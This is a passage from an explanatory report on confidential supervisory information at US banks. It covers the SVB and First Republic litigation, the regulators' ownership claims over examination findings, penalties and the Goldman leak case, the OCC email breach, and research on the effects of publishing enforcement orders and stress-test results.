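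In August 2026 the judge also allowed a fraud claim against the auditor, KPMG. Her order in *In re SVB Financial Group Securities Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records the investors' allegation that KPMG ignored warning signs, including regulatory findings. The investors had left this claim out of their main complaint because they lacked evidence of what KPMG knew, which they later found in the firm's internal papers. Auditors may lawfully read a regulator's findings about a bank, so this claim should worry any firm that reads a liquidity MRA and then approves accounts that assume the bank can hold its securities to maturity. Claims Journal's *Investors Settle With KPMG Over Silicon Valley Bank Collapse* (2026) reports that KPMG settled in November for $224.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. The case continues against the other defendants.

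These rulings do not establish a duty to publish supervisory findings. At this stage the judge assumes that the investors' allegations are true, and she has focused on what SVB and KPMG said. The findings matter mainly as evidence that the speakers knew their statements were misleading.

In a similar case about First Republic, which failed in May 2023, investors alleged that executives had called the bank's deposits "stable" and that KPMG knew of the risks from regulatory documents. The judge in *Kusen v. Herbert* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) dismissed the suit because the investors had not first completed the FDIC's claims process for failed banks. She did not consider whether anyone had misled them.

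### Would disclosure have saved SVB?

Secrecy arguably gave SVB's managers time to avoid fixing the problem. When examiners sent the liquidity letter in November 2021, the share price was two weeks from its peak and interest rates had not yet begun to rise. SVB could have raised capital on good terms and sold securities without large losses. Shareholders who had read the letter would have had reason to demand both. The findings had much less effect in private. The reviewers concluded that SVB's board often treated them as a compliance exercise, and executives' pay depended on short-term profits and took no account of risk. In 2022 managers removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates.

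This assumes that investors would have understood the findings. In the Federal Reserve's list of the 31 findings still open when SVB failed, about 15 concerned technology, data or outside suppliers, and only seven concerned liquidity or interest rates. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argues that examiners did not direct their findings at the financial risks that sank the bank. Publishing the ratings might even have reassured people, because the August 2022 letter still rated liquidity 2 and said that SVB had a sufficient buffer.

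Alternatively, disclosure might only have brought the run forward. Flannery and Sorescu (2023) argue that SVB's securities losses drew attention only when it announced the share issue, and that this set off the run. A published downgrade could have drawn attention to the same losses in August 2022, when the bank was already failing its own liquidity test and its depositors were mostly uninsured and closely connected. The Board's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) blamed the outflow partly on how poorly managers communicated their plan to raise capital, but better communication would not have removed the losses.

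Both readings seem right, but for different dates. Disclosure in November 2021 would probably have helped, because SVB could still have fixed the problem cheaply. By August 2022 it would more likely have started a run, and it is not clear that failing seven months earlier would have cost anyone less. This is a judgement about one unusual bank. Research on how markets react to disclosed findings provides broader evidence.

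Timing also matters for disclosures that contain no CSI. SVB's announcement of 8 March mentioned no findings, and depositors still ran. Example Bank's third draft could also frighten its ten largest depositors, so the bank should publish the draft's figures while it can still borrow easily and sell securities without large losses.

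## Ownership, penalties and leaks

Example Bank keeps its report of examination on its own server, and its secretary wrote the minutes that discuss the liquidity MRA. Under the Federal Reserve's rule, the report and that passage in the minutes both belong to the Federal Reserve Board. This claim of ownership has mattered mainly because it lets the agencies warn that unauthorised disclosure could be theft. The OCC made a similar claim and warning, but in August 2026 it proposed to narrow the claim and drop the warning.

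### What the Board owns

Ownership is clearest for the paper a report is printed on. If the Reserve Bank lends Example Bank a printed report, it can ask for the report back, and an employee who sells it has sold someone else's property. But a person who photographs the report doesn't take the paper, and most reports are now electronic files.

In its rule, the Board claims to own the information itself, so the rule covers an email saying "we are a 3" and arguably a treasurer's memory of that rating. Property law seldom gives anyone that much control over a fact. Copyright protects wording, not facts, and it doesn't cover works that US government employees write as part of their jobs, though Reserve Bank staff may not count as government employees for this purpose. Trade secret law does protect facts, but only if secrecy makes them economically valuable.

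A duty of confidence would explain most of what the rule does without a claim that the Board owns the information. That duty binds people who received the information on the understanding that they would keep it secret, such as the bank, its lawyers and a consultant who signed an agreement. It generally would not bind a stranger who finds the report on a train. The Board wants to bind the stranger too, so its rule (eCFR) extends to anyone who "otherwise possesses the information". The Board also restated its ownership claim when it last revised the rule, a change that the law firm Arnold & Porter (2019) listed in its summary of the draft.

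No banking statute seems to make examination findings the Board's property, and claiming ownership did not help the Board in *Bankers Trust*. The Board also applies the idea inconsistently. For FOIA purposes, a "record of the Board" is something that the Board or a Reserve Bank created or obtained and that the Board controls, so minutes that Example Bank never handed over do not qualify. The Board therefore treats the passage on the MRA in those minutes as its property when the bank wants to disclose it, but not as its record when a journalist requests it.

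### The OCC's narrower claim

The OCC's current rule also makes all non-public OCC information the agency's property. Proposed section 4.13(d) would limit this. Information would be the OCC's property to the extent that the OCC possesses it. Information that anyone else receives, with or without permission, would be the OCC's property "to the extent that the information is restricted from further disclosure". The OCC mentions only the first of these provisions when it explains its definitions, which makes the proposal sound more generous than it is.

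If Example Bank had a national charter, the business plan on its own server would belong to the bank, and the copy in the OCC's files would belong to the OCC. It would be harder to say who owns the bank's copy of the report of examination. The bank could show it to an affiliate under the new sharing permissions, and the OCC's property interest would amount to its power to stop the bank from showing it to anyone those permissions don't cover. The OCC would keep that interest even if a thief took the report.

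The OCC says it wants the change to remove any doubt that a bank owns its own business documents, and to make the agency's property rights extend exactly as far as its restrictions on sharing. It also wants to follow recent court decisions and the administration's policy against "overcriminalization", which President Trump set out in a May 2025 executive order.

Given that last aim, the OCC could delete the property clause and lose very little. If the OCC owns information only so far as it may forbid disclosure, ownership cannot be the reason it may forbid disclosure. The OCC also does not need ownership to recover a leaked document, because another part of the draft lets it order people to stop using misused information and to return or destroy it.

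The OCC asks commenters about two broader versions. In one, it would own all non-public information except what a bank discloses under the new permissions. In the other, it would own everything it had not expressly released in response to a request. Either would bring back the old problem, because a bank's ordinary files would again contain government property, and stealing government property is a federal crime.

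### Fines and bans

Most penalties for disclosing CSI are civil and do not depend on who owns it. Under 12 U.S.C. 1818, a banking agency can order a bank or an "institution-affiliated party" to stop a practice, and can fine either of them for breaking a regulation. Institution-affiliated parties include directors, employees and controlling shareholders. The statute sets three maximum fines, which adjustments for inflation have since more than doubled:

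- $5,000 a day for an ordinary violation;
- $25,000 a day if the violation is part of a pattern, causes more than a minimal loss to the bank, or brings the violator a gain;
- $1 million a day for someone who breaks the rule knowingly and, knowingly or recklessly, causes the bank a substantial loss or makes a substantial gain. For a bank, the limit is 1 per cent of its assets if that is less.

The agency can also ban a person from the banking industry, but it has to prove more. It must show misconduct, such as breaking a regulation; a harmful result, such as a probable loss to the bank or a gain to the person; and either personal dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

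Suppose Example Bank's treasurer sends the liquidity MRA to a credit analyst because her email program filled in the wrong address. She has broken the rule, but a large fine is unlikely and a ban almost impossible, since she was careless rather than dishonest. A loan officer who takes the report to a competitor to win a job there risks both. *Confidential Supervisory Information* (Smith, 2020) describes a case where the Federal Reserve settled for less. A bank employee who had apparently disclosed a copy of a report of examination consented to a cease-and-desist order after leaving the bank.

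### Goldman Sachs, 2014 to 2016

The best-known misuse of examination findings involved Rohit Bansal, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In July 2014 he joined the Goldman Sachs group that advised banks, and one of its clients was a bank he had helped to supervise. The New York Fed had told him not to work for that bank until February 2015, but Goldman assigned him to work for it anyway.

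Bansal had kept confidential documents from his old job and got more from Jason Gross, a friend who still worked at the New York Fed. In September 2014 the two men went to a birthday dinner for Bansal's boss at Goldman, Joseph Jiampietro, and afterwards Bansal emailed Jiampietro details of the client's upcoming examination rating. Within days a colleague noticed confidential supervisory material in the group's work and alerted Goldman's compliance department. Goldman reported the matter to the authorities and dismissed Bansal and Jiampietro.

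An adviser who knows a client's next rating can tell the client what will worry its examiners, and so seem unusually perceptive. The Federal Reserve later found that Goldman staff had been using CSI in presentations to win business from clients and prospective clients since at least 2012, before Bansal arrived.

| Who | What they did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Rohit Bansal | Kept, obtained and used confidential documents | Pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour under section 641; two years' probation, 300 hours of community service and a $5,000 fine |
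| Jason Gross | Passed documents to Bansal | Pleaded guilty to the same offence; one year's probation, 200 hours of community service and a $2,000 fine |
| Goldman Sachs | Failed to supervise Bansal; used CSI to seek business | $50 million to New York's Department of Financial Services in 2015, and three years without new consulting work that needed the department's confidential information; $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve in 2016, and an order to improve its controls |
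| Joseph Jiampietro | According to the Federal Reserve, used and disclosed CSI | The Federal Reserve began proceedings in 2016 for a $337,500 fine and a permanent ban; he denied wrongdoing |

The convictions also limited future work in banking, because a person convicted of a crime of dishonesty generally needs the FDIC's consent to work at an insured bank. Even so, the criminal sentences were light. Goldman paid $86.3 million, all in civil penalties. It was the party best able to prevent the misuse, because it could have kept Bansal away from his former bank.

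### Are examination findings a "thing of value"?

Bansal and Gross pleaded guilty under 18 U.S.C. 641, which punishes anyone who steals or "knowingly converts" a record, money or "thing of value of the United States", or sells it without authority. It also covers anyone who receives such a thing knowing it was stolen. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, or one year if the thing is worth $1,000 or less. Congress did not write the statute for bank examinations, so a prosecutor has to show that a finding is something a person can steal from the government.

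For a long time that looked fairly easy. In 1979 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, upheld convictions for selling information from the Drug Enforcement Administration's files about its informants. All three federal banking agencies took the view that section 641 could apply to CSI. The threat of prosecution discouraged banks from sharing information internally and with their advisers, according to *10 Key Takeaways from the Federal Reserve's Final Rule on CSI*, by De Ghenghi, Guynn and colleagues. In 2020 the Board tried to reassure banks that people who disclosed CSI without criminal intent, for instance by accident, would not face prosecution. This would help the treasurer who misaddressed an email, but a chief executive who deliberately told a merger partner about an MRA because he thought the rule allowed it might still worry about how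 a prosecutor would see his intent.

*United States v. Blaszczak* then cast doubt on the theory. David Blaszczak had left the federal agency that runs Medicare to consult for hedge funds. A friend at the agency told him about planned cuts to what Medicare pays for certain treatments, and Blaszczak told investors, who bet against the companies that would lose money. In 2018, a jury convicted the defendants of converting government property and of fraud, but acquitted them of ordinary insider trading. The Second Circuit at first upheld the convictions, holding that the agency had a property right in its confidential plans.

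In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court unanimously held that New Jersey officials had not committed fraud under the federal statutes when they closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge to punish a mayor who would not endorse the governor. It reasoned that the officials had misused regulatory power but had not aimed to take the government's property. The Court then told the Second Circuit to reconsider *Blaszczak*.

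The Justice Department reversed its position and told the Second Circuit that confidential government information typically counts as property under the fraud statutes only if it has "economic value in the hands of the relevant government entity". It said a "related, though not necessarily identical" analysis applied to a thing of value under section 641. The Medicare agency's plans were worth a great deal to a hedge fund, but the agency had them only because it regulates. In December 2022 the court held, by two votes to one, that the plans were neither property nor a thing of value.

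The same reasoning seems to fit Example Bank's rating. A short seller would pay for it, but the Federal Reserve does not sell ratings and would lose no money if one leaked. Ratings help to set the premiums banks pay the FDIC for insurance, but a leak would not change the premium, so a prosecutor who cited this link would have a weak argument.

Section 641 still has limited use against people who leak bank examiners' findings. It lists a "record" separately from a thing of value, and a person who walks out with the Reserve Bank's only printed copy has taken a record. Someone who forwards a file has less clearly taken one, because the agency still has the original. *Blaszczak* also binds the federal courts in only three states, but one of them is New York, where a case about Wall Street is most likely to be heard. If Bansal and Gross faced the same charge there today, they would have a good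 defence to the claim that they stole information, and prosecutors would probably have to base the charge on the documents instead.

### Why the OCC would drop the warning

The OCC cites both decisions in explaining why it would remove section 641 from its disclosure rule. It says that the reference "may be contrary to controlling legal authorities" and that the agency cannot enforce the statute, since only the Justice Department can prosecute. It also thinks the warning about section 641 has made banks reluctant to share information they may lawfully share, and even to ask for permission. The OCC would also remove the warning from its bulletins and examination reports. It could still refer a leak to prosecutors, but would not expect to do so "absent extraordinary circumstances".

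The draft still lists section 641 among the statutes that authorise the rule, and a model court filing at the end cites the section as a reason why OCC records are confidential. The model order printed next to the filing does not cite it, so the citation in the filing looks like an oversight.

The OCC is right to remove the warning, which mostly frightened careful people. A bank's general counsel reads the rule and advises the chief executive to say nothing, but someone like Bansal probably never reads it. The other penalties would stay. Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References* (2026) notes that the OCC keeps its civil powers and that trading on the information may still break anti-fraud laws. It also warns that banks may need to be more vigilant. If a merger partner used a bank's findings to profit from another deal,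 the OCC could examine whether the bank had properly controlled the disclosure.

Criminal law also restricts what examiners may disclose. Under 18 U.S.C. 1905, a federal employee who discloses confidential business information without authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose the job. Section 1906 makes it a crime for a bank examiner to reveal the names of a bank's borrowers or the collateral for their loans without permission. Neither statute requires a prosecutor to prove that the information was government property. If Congress wants to make leaking a CAMELS rating a crime, it could pass a similar statute, which would be fairer than extending a theft law to cover leaks.

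### When a finding gets out

Suppose the treasurer notices her misaddressed email an hour later. The Federal Reserve's disclosure rule sets no procedure for reporting an accidental disclosure, but the bank should tell its Reserve Bank contact the same day, because examiners will judge it more harshly if they hear of the leak from someone else. It should also ask the analyst to delete the message, confirm in writing that he has not passed it on, and promise to keep the contents confidential. Without that promise, an SEC rule against telling analysts things that other investors don't know may require Example Bank to publish the MRA, which it could not do without the Board's permission.

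If the analyst has already told a newspaper, the bank can neither confirm nor correct the story, because the finding remains CSI even after it is printed. The bank can point to its published liquidity figures, which is another reason to publish them in advance. It can also ask the Board to comment or to authorise a reply, since even a false rumour about a bank's liquidity can start a run.

The newspaper is in a stronger position than the bank. The OCC's draft forbids any person who obtains the agency's information without authority from copying or disclosing it, and its definition of a person would include a newspaper. But in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded telephone call on a matter of public concern, because he had taken no part in the recording. A reporter who only received a leaked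 examination report could make a similar argument. The agencies can punish the leaker, but they probably cannot stop publication by claiming to own the report.

### The breach at the OCC

The largest known exposure of examination material in recent years came from a regulator. On 11 February 2025 the OCC learned of unusual activity between an administrative account on its network and its employees' mailboxes. The next day it confirmed that the activity was unauthorized and disabled the account. It announced an email security incident later that month, and on 8 April it notified Congress that the incident was a major one. The intruders had accessed emails containing highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition, which examiners used in their work. Bloomberg News reported that the intruders had been reading about 100 officials' emails since mid-2023 and had access to roughly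 150,000 messages.

The OCC's acting head, Rodney Hood, blamed the breach in part on "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies." JPMorgan Chase and BNY, two of the country's largest banking groups, reduced the information they sent the OCC electronically. Banks rarely do this to a regulator with a legal right to their records. Their response suggests that agencies can lose banks' cooperation through poor security as well as through deliberate disclosure.

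Campbell (2026), in *Fed officials mishandled sensitive information*, reports that the Federal Reserve's inspector general found the Fed had failed to keep critical economic information from "foreign adversaries". That information was not CSI, but a bank would reasonably consider the finding when deciding how much to email its examiners.

### What the agencies promised in July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC issued a joint statement, *Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach for the Handling of Highly Sensitive Information*. It gives four examples of highly sensitive information: diagrams of a bank's technology and networks, detailed results of penetration tests (in which a bank hires people to try to break into its systems), technical details of particular weaknesses in its controls, and plans for replacing senior staff. An intruder could use most of these to attack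 the bank directly.

The bank has to identify such material when examiners ask for it. The examiners then discuss with the bank whether it qualifies and how to protect it. They may read it on the bank's premises or directly on its systems, or accept a redacted version or a summary. If they decide that the agency needs a copy for its records, they can still take one with their superiors' approval. A bank that objects can raise its concern with its primary federal regulator.

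Banks generally welcomed this. The Bank Policy Institute (BPI), which represents large banks, said the agencies had made clear that banks could keep control of highly sensitive data within their own systems. That reading is a little optimistic, since the agencies promised only to "consider" the alternatives. Because the approach relies on banks to flag the material, trade groups produced guidance on how to recognise it, published as SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026).

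The agencies also promised to tell banks about a material compromise of CSI, whether confirmed or only potential, within 72 hours. According to the press release distributed by the FDIC (2026), the 72 hours run from "discovery". Under the statement itself, they start later, once the agency has a reasonable basis to believe that a compromise has occurred and has determined which banks it affects. In a case like the OCC's, someone would have to search 150,000 emails to identify the banks discussed. An agency could spend weeks on this and still keep its promise, although the banks would want the warning most during those weeks.

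Banks have a stricter deadline for telling the agencies about incidents than the agencies have for telling banks. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, contrasts the 36 hours that a regulation gives banks with the 72 hours that the agencies have allowed themselves "in a memo nobody can enforce". The agencies' statement does disclaim creating any right that a bank could enforce in court. The Federal Reserve can therefore fine Example Bank for reporting late, while Example Bank can only complain if the Federal Reserve is late.

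The criticism is fair about enforcement, but the two deadlines cover different events. The 36-hour rule applies when an incident has seriously disrupted a bank's operations or is reasonably likely to disrupt them, and the 36 hours start when the bank determines that such an incident has occurred. The rule might never apply to an intruder who secretly copied a bank's email for 18 months. The agencies' promise covers that kind of loss, so in this respect it is broader than the duty on banks.

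The agencies could fix the main weakness by putting the promise to notify banks into a regulation, with a deadline that runs from when they discover a leak. The regulation could require a general warning to every bank that might be affected, with details to follow. The agencies would probably resist letting banks sue over a late notice, but they could require themselves to report each one to Congress, which would at least embarrass an agency that kept missing the deadline.

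On-site review cannot protect the findings themselves. Example Bank can ask examiners to review its network diagrams on its premises, but they will write and store the liquidity MRA and the rating of 3 on the Federal Reserve's systems.

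## Publishing findings, and what studies show about it

Regulators publish some of their findings, including formal enforcement orders such as the consent order that Example Bank might sign. Congress has required the agencies to publish such orders since 1989. Economists have used that change to study how publication affects banks, depositors and regulators, and their results bear on some of the usual arguments for secrecy.

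### What American regulators publish

Before 1989, a formal order to a troubled bank was generally as secret as the examination report behind it. In 1985, the FDIC proposed publishing its orders so that depositors and other lenders would watch banks more closely. Continental Illinois, then one of the largest American banks, had failed the year before. *Regulators’ Disclosure Decisions* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019) recounts that banks warned publication would cause runs. Only 57 of the 768 comment letters supported the plan, and it stalled.

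Congress imposed the duty, now in 12 U.S.C. 1818(u), four years later, while hundreds of savings and loan associations were failing. At first it covered cease-and-desist orders but not written agreements, so a bank could avoid publicity by negotiating an agreement instead. Congress extended the duty to written agreements in November 1990, according to *The Impact of Greater Bank Disclosure Amidst a Banking Crisis* (Jordan, Peek and Rosengren, 1999). An agency may still delay publishing a final order for a reasonable time if it determines in writing that publication would seriously threaten the bank's safety.

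An order sets out what the bank must do but does not give the bank's rating, though readers can make a fair guess at it. Jordan and colleagues cite a count in which 89 per cent of the 2,398 formal actions the FDIC took on safety and soundness grounds between 1980 and 1995 were against banks rated 4 or 5. Example Bank is rated 3, so an order might lead investors to think its rating is worse than it is, and the bank could not correct them.

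The agencies also publish ratings under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages banks to lend in the neighbourhoods where they take deposits, including poor ones. Under 12 U.S.C. 2906, examiners write an evaluation in two sections. The public section gives the rating, from "outstanding" to "substantial noncompliance", and the reasons for it. The confidential section contains anything that identifies customers or people who spoke in confidence, and statements the agency considers too sensitive or speculative to release. A bad rating of this kind may embarrass Example Bank, but it gives depositors no reason to fear for their money.

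Stress test results are closer to what an examination covers. In a stress test, the Federal Reserve estimates how much a large bank would lose in an imagined severe recession and how much capital it would have left. It first published results bank by bank in 2009, for the 19 largest banking groups. According to *Should Regulators Reveal Information About Banks?*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, the Federal Reserve disclosed less detail in 2011. It has since published bank-level results regularly. Example Bank is too small to take part.

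In October 2025 the Federal Reserve Board (2025) proposed to go further and invite public comment on the models and scenarios behind the tests. Bowman argued that the Board should not set capital requirements without public scrutiny. The Board also wanted to avoid a lawsuit. The drawback is that a bank that knows the test in advance can buy assets that do well in it but might not do well in a real recession.

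An older power, under 12 U.S.C. 481, lets the OCC publish a national bank's whole examination report if the bank has not complied with the OCC's recommendations within 120 days of being notified of them. The OCC must first give the bank 90 days' notice. A national bank that ignored its liquidity MRA could therefore have the rest of the report published too, including the examiners' opinion of its head of information technology. The power seems to have little practical use today, because an enforceable order is quicker and reveals only what the bank has to fix.

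Some officials have wanted regulators to make more examination findings public. *Should More Supervisory Information Be Publicly Disclosed?* (2003), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, sets out the argument that investors who see these findings can value a bank more accurately and put pressure on its managers. In 2016 the FDIC's vice chairman, Thomas Hoenig, said regulators should consider making large banks disclose material findings, such as examiners' concerns about weak controls or poor loan reviews, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC’s Hoenig Calls for Disclosure of Large Bank Exam Info* (2016).

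### Two European practices

European supervisors publish some conclusions that would be CSI in the United States. Since 2020 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has published each bank's "Pillar 2 requirement", the extra capital the bank must hold against risks that the general rules do not adequately cover. Supervisors set the requirement based on their yearly assessment of the bank, so readers can compare banks' requirements and infer which banks worry supervisors more. The ECB does not publish the scores behind the requirement, nor its non-binding guidance on how much more capital each bank should hold.

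Denmark comes closer to publishing the findings themselves. After inspecting a bank, the Danish Financial Supervisory Authority writes a short public statement of what the inspectors looked at and what they ordered the bank to correct. The bank has to put this statement on its own website. If Example Bank were Danish, its large depositors could probably have read that inspectors had told it to improve its liquidity forecast.

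The Danish and euro-area authorities both publish a conclusion and keep most of the working papers secret. American regulators do much the same with community reinvestment ratings, but they publish findings about a bank's safety only when those lead to a formal order. Supervision still functions in Denmark and the euro area, so this kind of publication evidently does not make it impossible. Publication might still make banks a little less forthcoming, which would be hard to see from outside.

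### Whether examiners know more than the market

Publishing findings would achieve little if investors already knew what examiners know, and early research suggested that they mostly did. One study of 58 banks in the mid-1980s found that examination ratings added almost nothing to market measures of risk in explaining the interest rates the banks paid on large deposits.

In *The Information Content of Bank Examinations*, Berger and Davies studied banking companies whose shares traded actively between 1985 and 1989. They compared how each company's share price moved around an examination with what movements in the wider market would predict. Shares tended to fall after a downgrade but did not rise after an upgrade, presumably because managers had already announced the good news.

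Because the ratings were secret, investors must have learned the bad news some other way. Insiders could have traded on it, which would have been illegal. But Berger and Davies also found signs that some of it reached the market through the banks' quarterly reports.

DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues (1998), in *The Informational Advantage of Specialized Monitors*, separated what examiners knew from what everyone knew. They worked in three steps:

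1. They used public figures, such as profits and overdue loans, to predict the examination ratings of 1,079 national banks between 1986 and 1995. The most likely rating in their model matched the actual one in 79 per cent of cases.
2. They treated the gap between the actual and predicted rating as the examiners' private information. If public figures predicted a 2.2 for Example Bank and examiners gave it a 3, the gap of 0.8 would count as bad news.
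3. They tested whether these gaps predicted later changes in the interest rates that investors demanded on the debt of the banks' 61 parent companies.

The gaps predicted those changes only when the news was bad. A typical increase in bad news (one standard deviation) went with a rise of 0.28 percentage points in the risk premium, about 13 per cent of the average premium. On $500 million of debt, that would cost $1.4 million a year. Investors took about nine months to learn all of the bad news. The journal version, *The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices* (DeYoung 2001), adds that investors priced in what regulators were likely to do about the problem.

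*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), a much larger study, confirms that ratings help predict failure, but only at short range. It used confidential data on more than 200,000 examinations between 2000 and 2023, when about 550 banks failed. Banks rated 1 or 2 almost never failed within three years, while about 6 per cent of those rated 4 and about 30 per cent of those rated 5 did. In random pairs of one bank that failed within a year and one that did not, the failing bank had the worse rating about 96 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. At longer horizons, however, simple ratios from banks' public reports predicted failure better than the ratings did.

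Ratings predict failure so well just before it happens partly because supervisors decide when to close a bank. A rating of 5 therefore reflects what the agencies intend to do as well as what they forecast.

The same data show that examination findings reach the public through banks' own accounts, even when nobody publishes the findings themselves. Correia and colleagues found that banks often corrected their published accounts just after an examination. A bank within a year of failing had a 30 per cent chance of revising its reported equity downwards in the quarter after an examination, and a 2 per cent chance of revising it upwards. At banks where federal and state examiners took turns leading examinations, corrections were more common when federal examiners led. Because the turns were fixed in advance, the examiners probably caused at least some of the corrections.

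An examiner who finds overvalued loans can therefore inform investors by making the bank restate the loans' value, without anyone disclosing a rating. This works less well for Example Bank because its problem is an unrealistic forecast, and its balance sheet would not change if examiners made it use a better one.

Secrecy also limits who can check this research. Outsiders cannot get the ratings, so most of these studies have an author at the Federal Reserve or the OCC. DeYoung and colleagues left some estimates out of their results table so that readers could not work out individual ratings. An economist outside the agencies cannot easily repeat these studies, though there is no particular reason to distrust their results.

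### Findings more than 25 years old

If the market learns examiners' bad news within about nine months, fear of a run cannot justify keeping an ordinary finding secret for decades. DeYoung and colleagues also cite research showing that ratings more than six months old predicted trouble less well than public financial ratios did. Depositors deciding whether to withdraw their money today would learn very little from a five-year-old rating of Example Bank.

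The main justification for the 25-year periods that the OCC and the FDIC proposed in 2026 must therefore be the need for candour. An examiner might write less frankly about a bank's managers if she expected them to read it in five years, while they were still working in the same city, but she is unlikely to care what they read in 25. This is a reason to remove names and personal criticism from documents released sooner, but not to withhold a bank's old rating or the subjects of its MRAs.

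The two proposals also differ in who would release the records. The OCC would release old records itself when someone requests them. It hopes that academics and the public will use them to understand how it supervises banks. It has asked whether it should combine or anonymise the data first, and whether 25 years is the right period. The FDIC's version, as Simpson Thacher describes it, would let a state bank disclose old findings about itself. Many banks that existed 25 years ago have since failed or merged, so researchers would often have nobody to ask.

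Kleymenova and Tomy made several FOIA requests to the FDIC and the National Archives for enforcement orders from before 1989 to use in their research, without success. Those orders are now at least 37 years old. Under the OCC's proposal, a researcher would have a good claim to similar orders against national banks.

### What happened when banks announced enforcement orders

In 1985 banks predicted that publishing orders would cause runs. Jordan and colleagues tested that prediction on the orders that followed the 1989 law, during the worst American banking crisis since the Depression. They began with 49 publicly traded bank holding companies whose main banks received formal orders between 1989 and 1994. They narrowed the sample to 35 by excluding companies whose share prices might have moved for other reasons, such as a merger announced at the same time, and companies whose shares rarely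 traded or had already fallen below $2.

The banks' shares fell by about 5 per cent, relative to the market, in the three days around the announcement, and were about 8 per cent down after a month. Total deposits fell by an average of only 1.7 per cent in the quarter of the announcement. Fixed-term deposits of $100,000 or more, which were at or above the insurance limit at the time, fell by about 10 per cent, while ordinary current-account balances rose a little. Many of the banks survived, and those that failed usually did so long after the announcement.

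The fall was smaller when investors already knew more. Shares in the four companies that had reported no loss-making quarters in the year before fell by 8.4 per cent, while shares in the nine that had reported three fell by only 1.4 per cent. This gives some support to the advice that Example Bank publish its liquidity figures early, since investors who already know about a weakness learn less from an order.

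The study also checked whether orders caused panic at other banks. After Bank of Boston became the first bank in New England to announce an order, shares in the region's other banks fell by 2.6 per cent on average. They fell by 6.1 per cent at the third of banks with the most commercial property loans and by 0.2 per cent at the third with the fewest. Falling property prices were the main cause of the region's trouble, so investors seem to have worked out which other banks had the same problem. Orders had no measurable effect on banks in other parts of the country.

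These results are good evidence that publishing a formal order does not normally cause a run, but weaker evidence about publishing an MRA or a rating. Regulators usually issue a formal order late, when much of the bad news is already out, so a first MRA might surprise depositors more. The sample is also small, and most of these banks' deposits were insured, whereas more than half of Example Bank's are uninsured. Depositors in 1990 had to telephone or visit a branch to move money, while Silicon Valley Bank's depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day.

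More recent work supports the worry about uninsured depositors. *Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks* (Martin, Puri and Ufier, 2018, revised December 2025) tracked individual accounts daily at one distressed bank. Uninsured depositors left after bad news from regulators, and deposit insurance reduced the outflow. Data from one bank can't establish how common this is, but daily records can reveal withdrawals that quarterly totals miss.

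Publicity may also affect borrowers. In *Trust in Banks and Borrower Behavior*, Chang, Tomy and Wang (2025) use survey data to link enforcement actions reported by local news media to significantly lower trust in banks and bankers. Lower trust is a drawback of publication even without a bank run, although it may be a reasonable response to learning that a bank has behaved badly.

### How regulators changed when the public could watch

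Publication also exposes the regulator's timing. After 1989, anyone could compare the date of an order with the date of a bank's collapse, and an agency looks careless if it issues the order after the bank has obviously collapsed.

To see whether agencies behaved differently, Kleymenova and Tomy had to find orders from the years when orders were secret. They used termination notices, which agencies had to publish when they ended an old order after 1989, and which named the bank and gave the order's original date. This method misses any order that began and ended before the law changed, so they looked back only four years and, in later versions, added some orders from 1983 and 1984 that they found in the National Archives.

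*Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) reports that regulators issued more orders after the change, acted sooner, and relied more on publicly visible signs of trouble. Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny* gives figures from an earlier draft of the paper, in which orders became 46 per cent longer and took 5.5 more years of education to understand. They also contained more standard wording, so the longer orders did not necessarily contain more information.

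The savings and loan crisis could explain some of this, because regulators had more failing banks to handle. The study therefore compared counties that had many newspapers for their population with those that had few. After 1989, regulators were 40 per cent more likely to issue an order where news circulation was higher, and they acted 31 per cent faster there. The crisis alone would not obviously produce that pattern, but places with more newspapers may have differed in other ways that affected their banks.

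The effects on banks were mixed. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2021) reports that uninsured deposits fell at banks under orders, especially when the news covered the order, while the banks' capital ratios and loan quality improved. But banks under published orders also failed sooner than banks under secret ones, by nearly nine months in the draft that Chicago Booth describes.

Whether failing sooner is bad depends on the bank. Publication destroyed a bank that could have recovered. But if the bank was already insolvent, nine more months would probably have added to its losses, which the deposit insurance fund would have paid for. Correia and colleagues give some reason to think the second case is common. They compared banks that happened to get a stricter federal examiner early in the 2008 financial crisis with similar banks that got a more lenient state one. The strictly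 supervised banks were more likely to fail, and failed about a year sooner, but their failures cost the insurance fund less. A drawback of strict supervision was that these banks also lent less during the crisis.

The exact numbers warrant some caution because they changed between drafts. In 2019 Kleymenova and Tomy estimated that banks with many bad loans were 1.27 times as likely as banks with few to receive an order before orders were made public, and 1.81 times as likely afterwards. In the later draft the figures were 1.48 and 1.75, a much smaller increase. The ratio rose in every version.

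### What markets learned from stress tests

Stress tests are the main case in which American regulators publish a new judgement about banks that may be healthy. The results are good news for some banks and bad news for others, so their effects on share prices cancel out in an average. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, therefore measured the size of each bank's share price movement, in either direction, and its trading volume. Both rose when the Federal Reserve disclosed results, and the effect seemed greater for riskier banks and those with more debt. Investors evidently learned something from the disclosures, and the study found no sign that they did less research of their own because of them.

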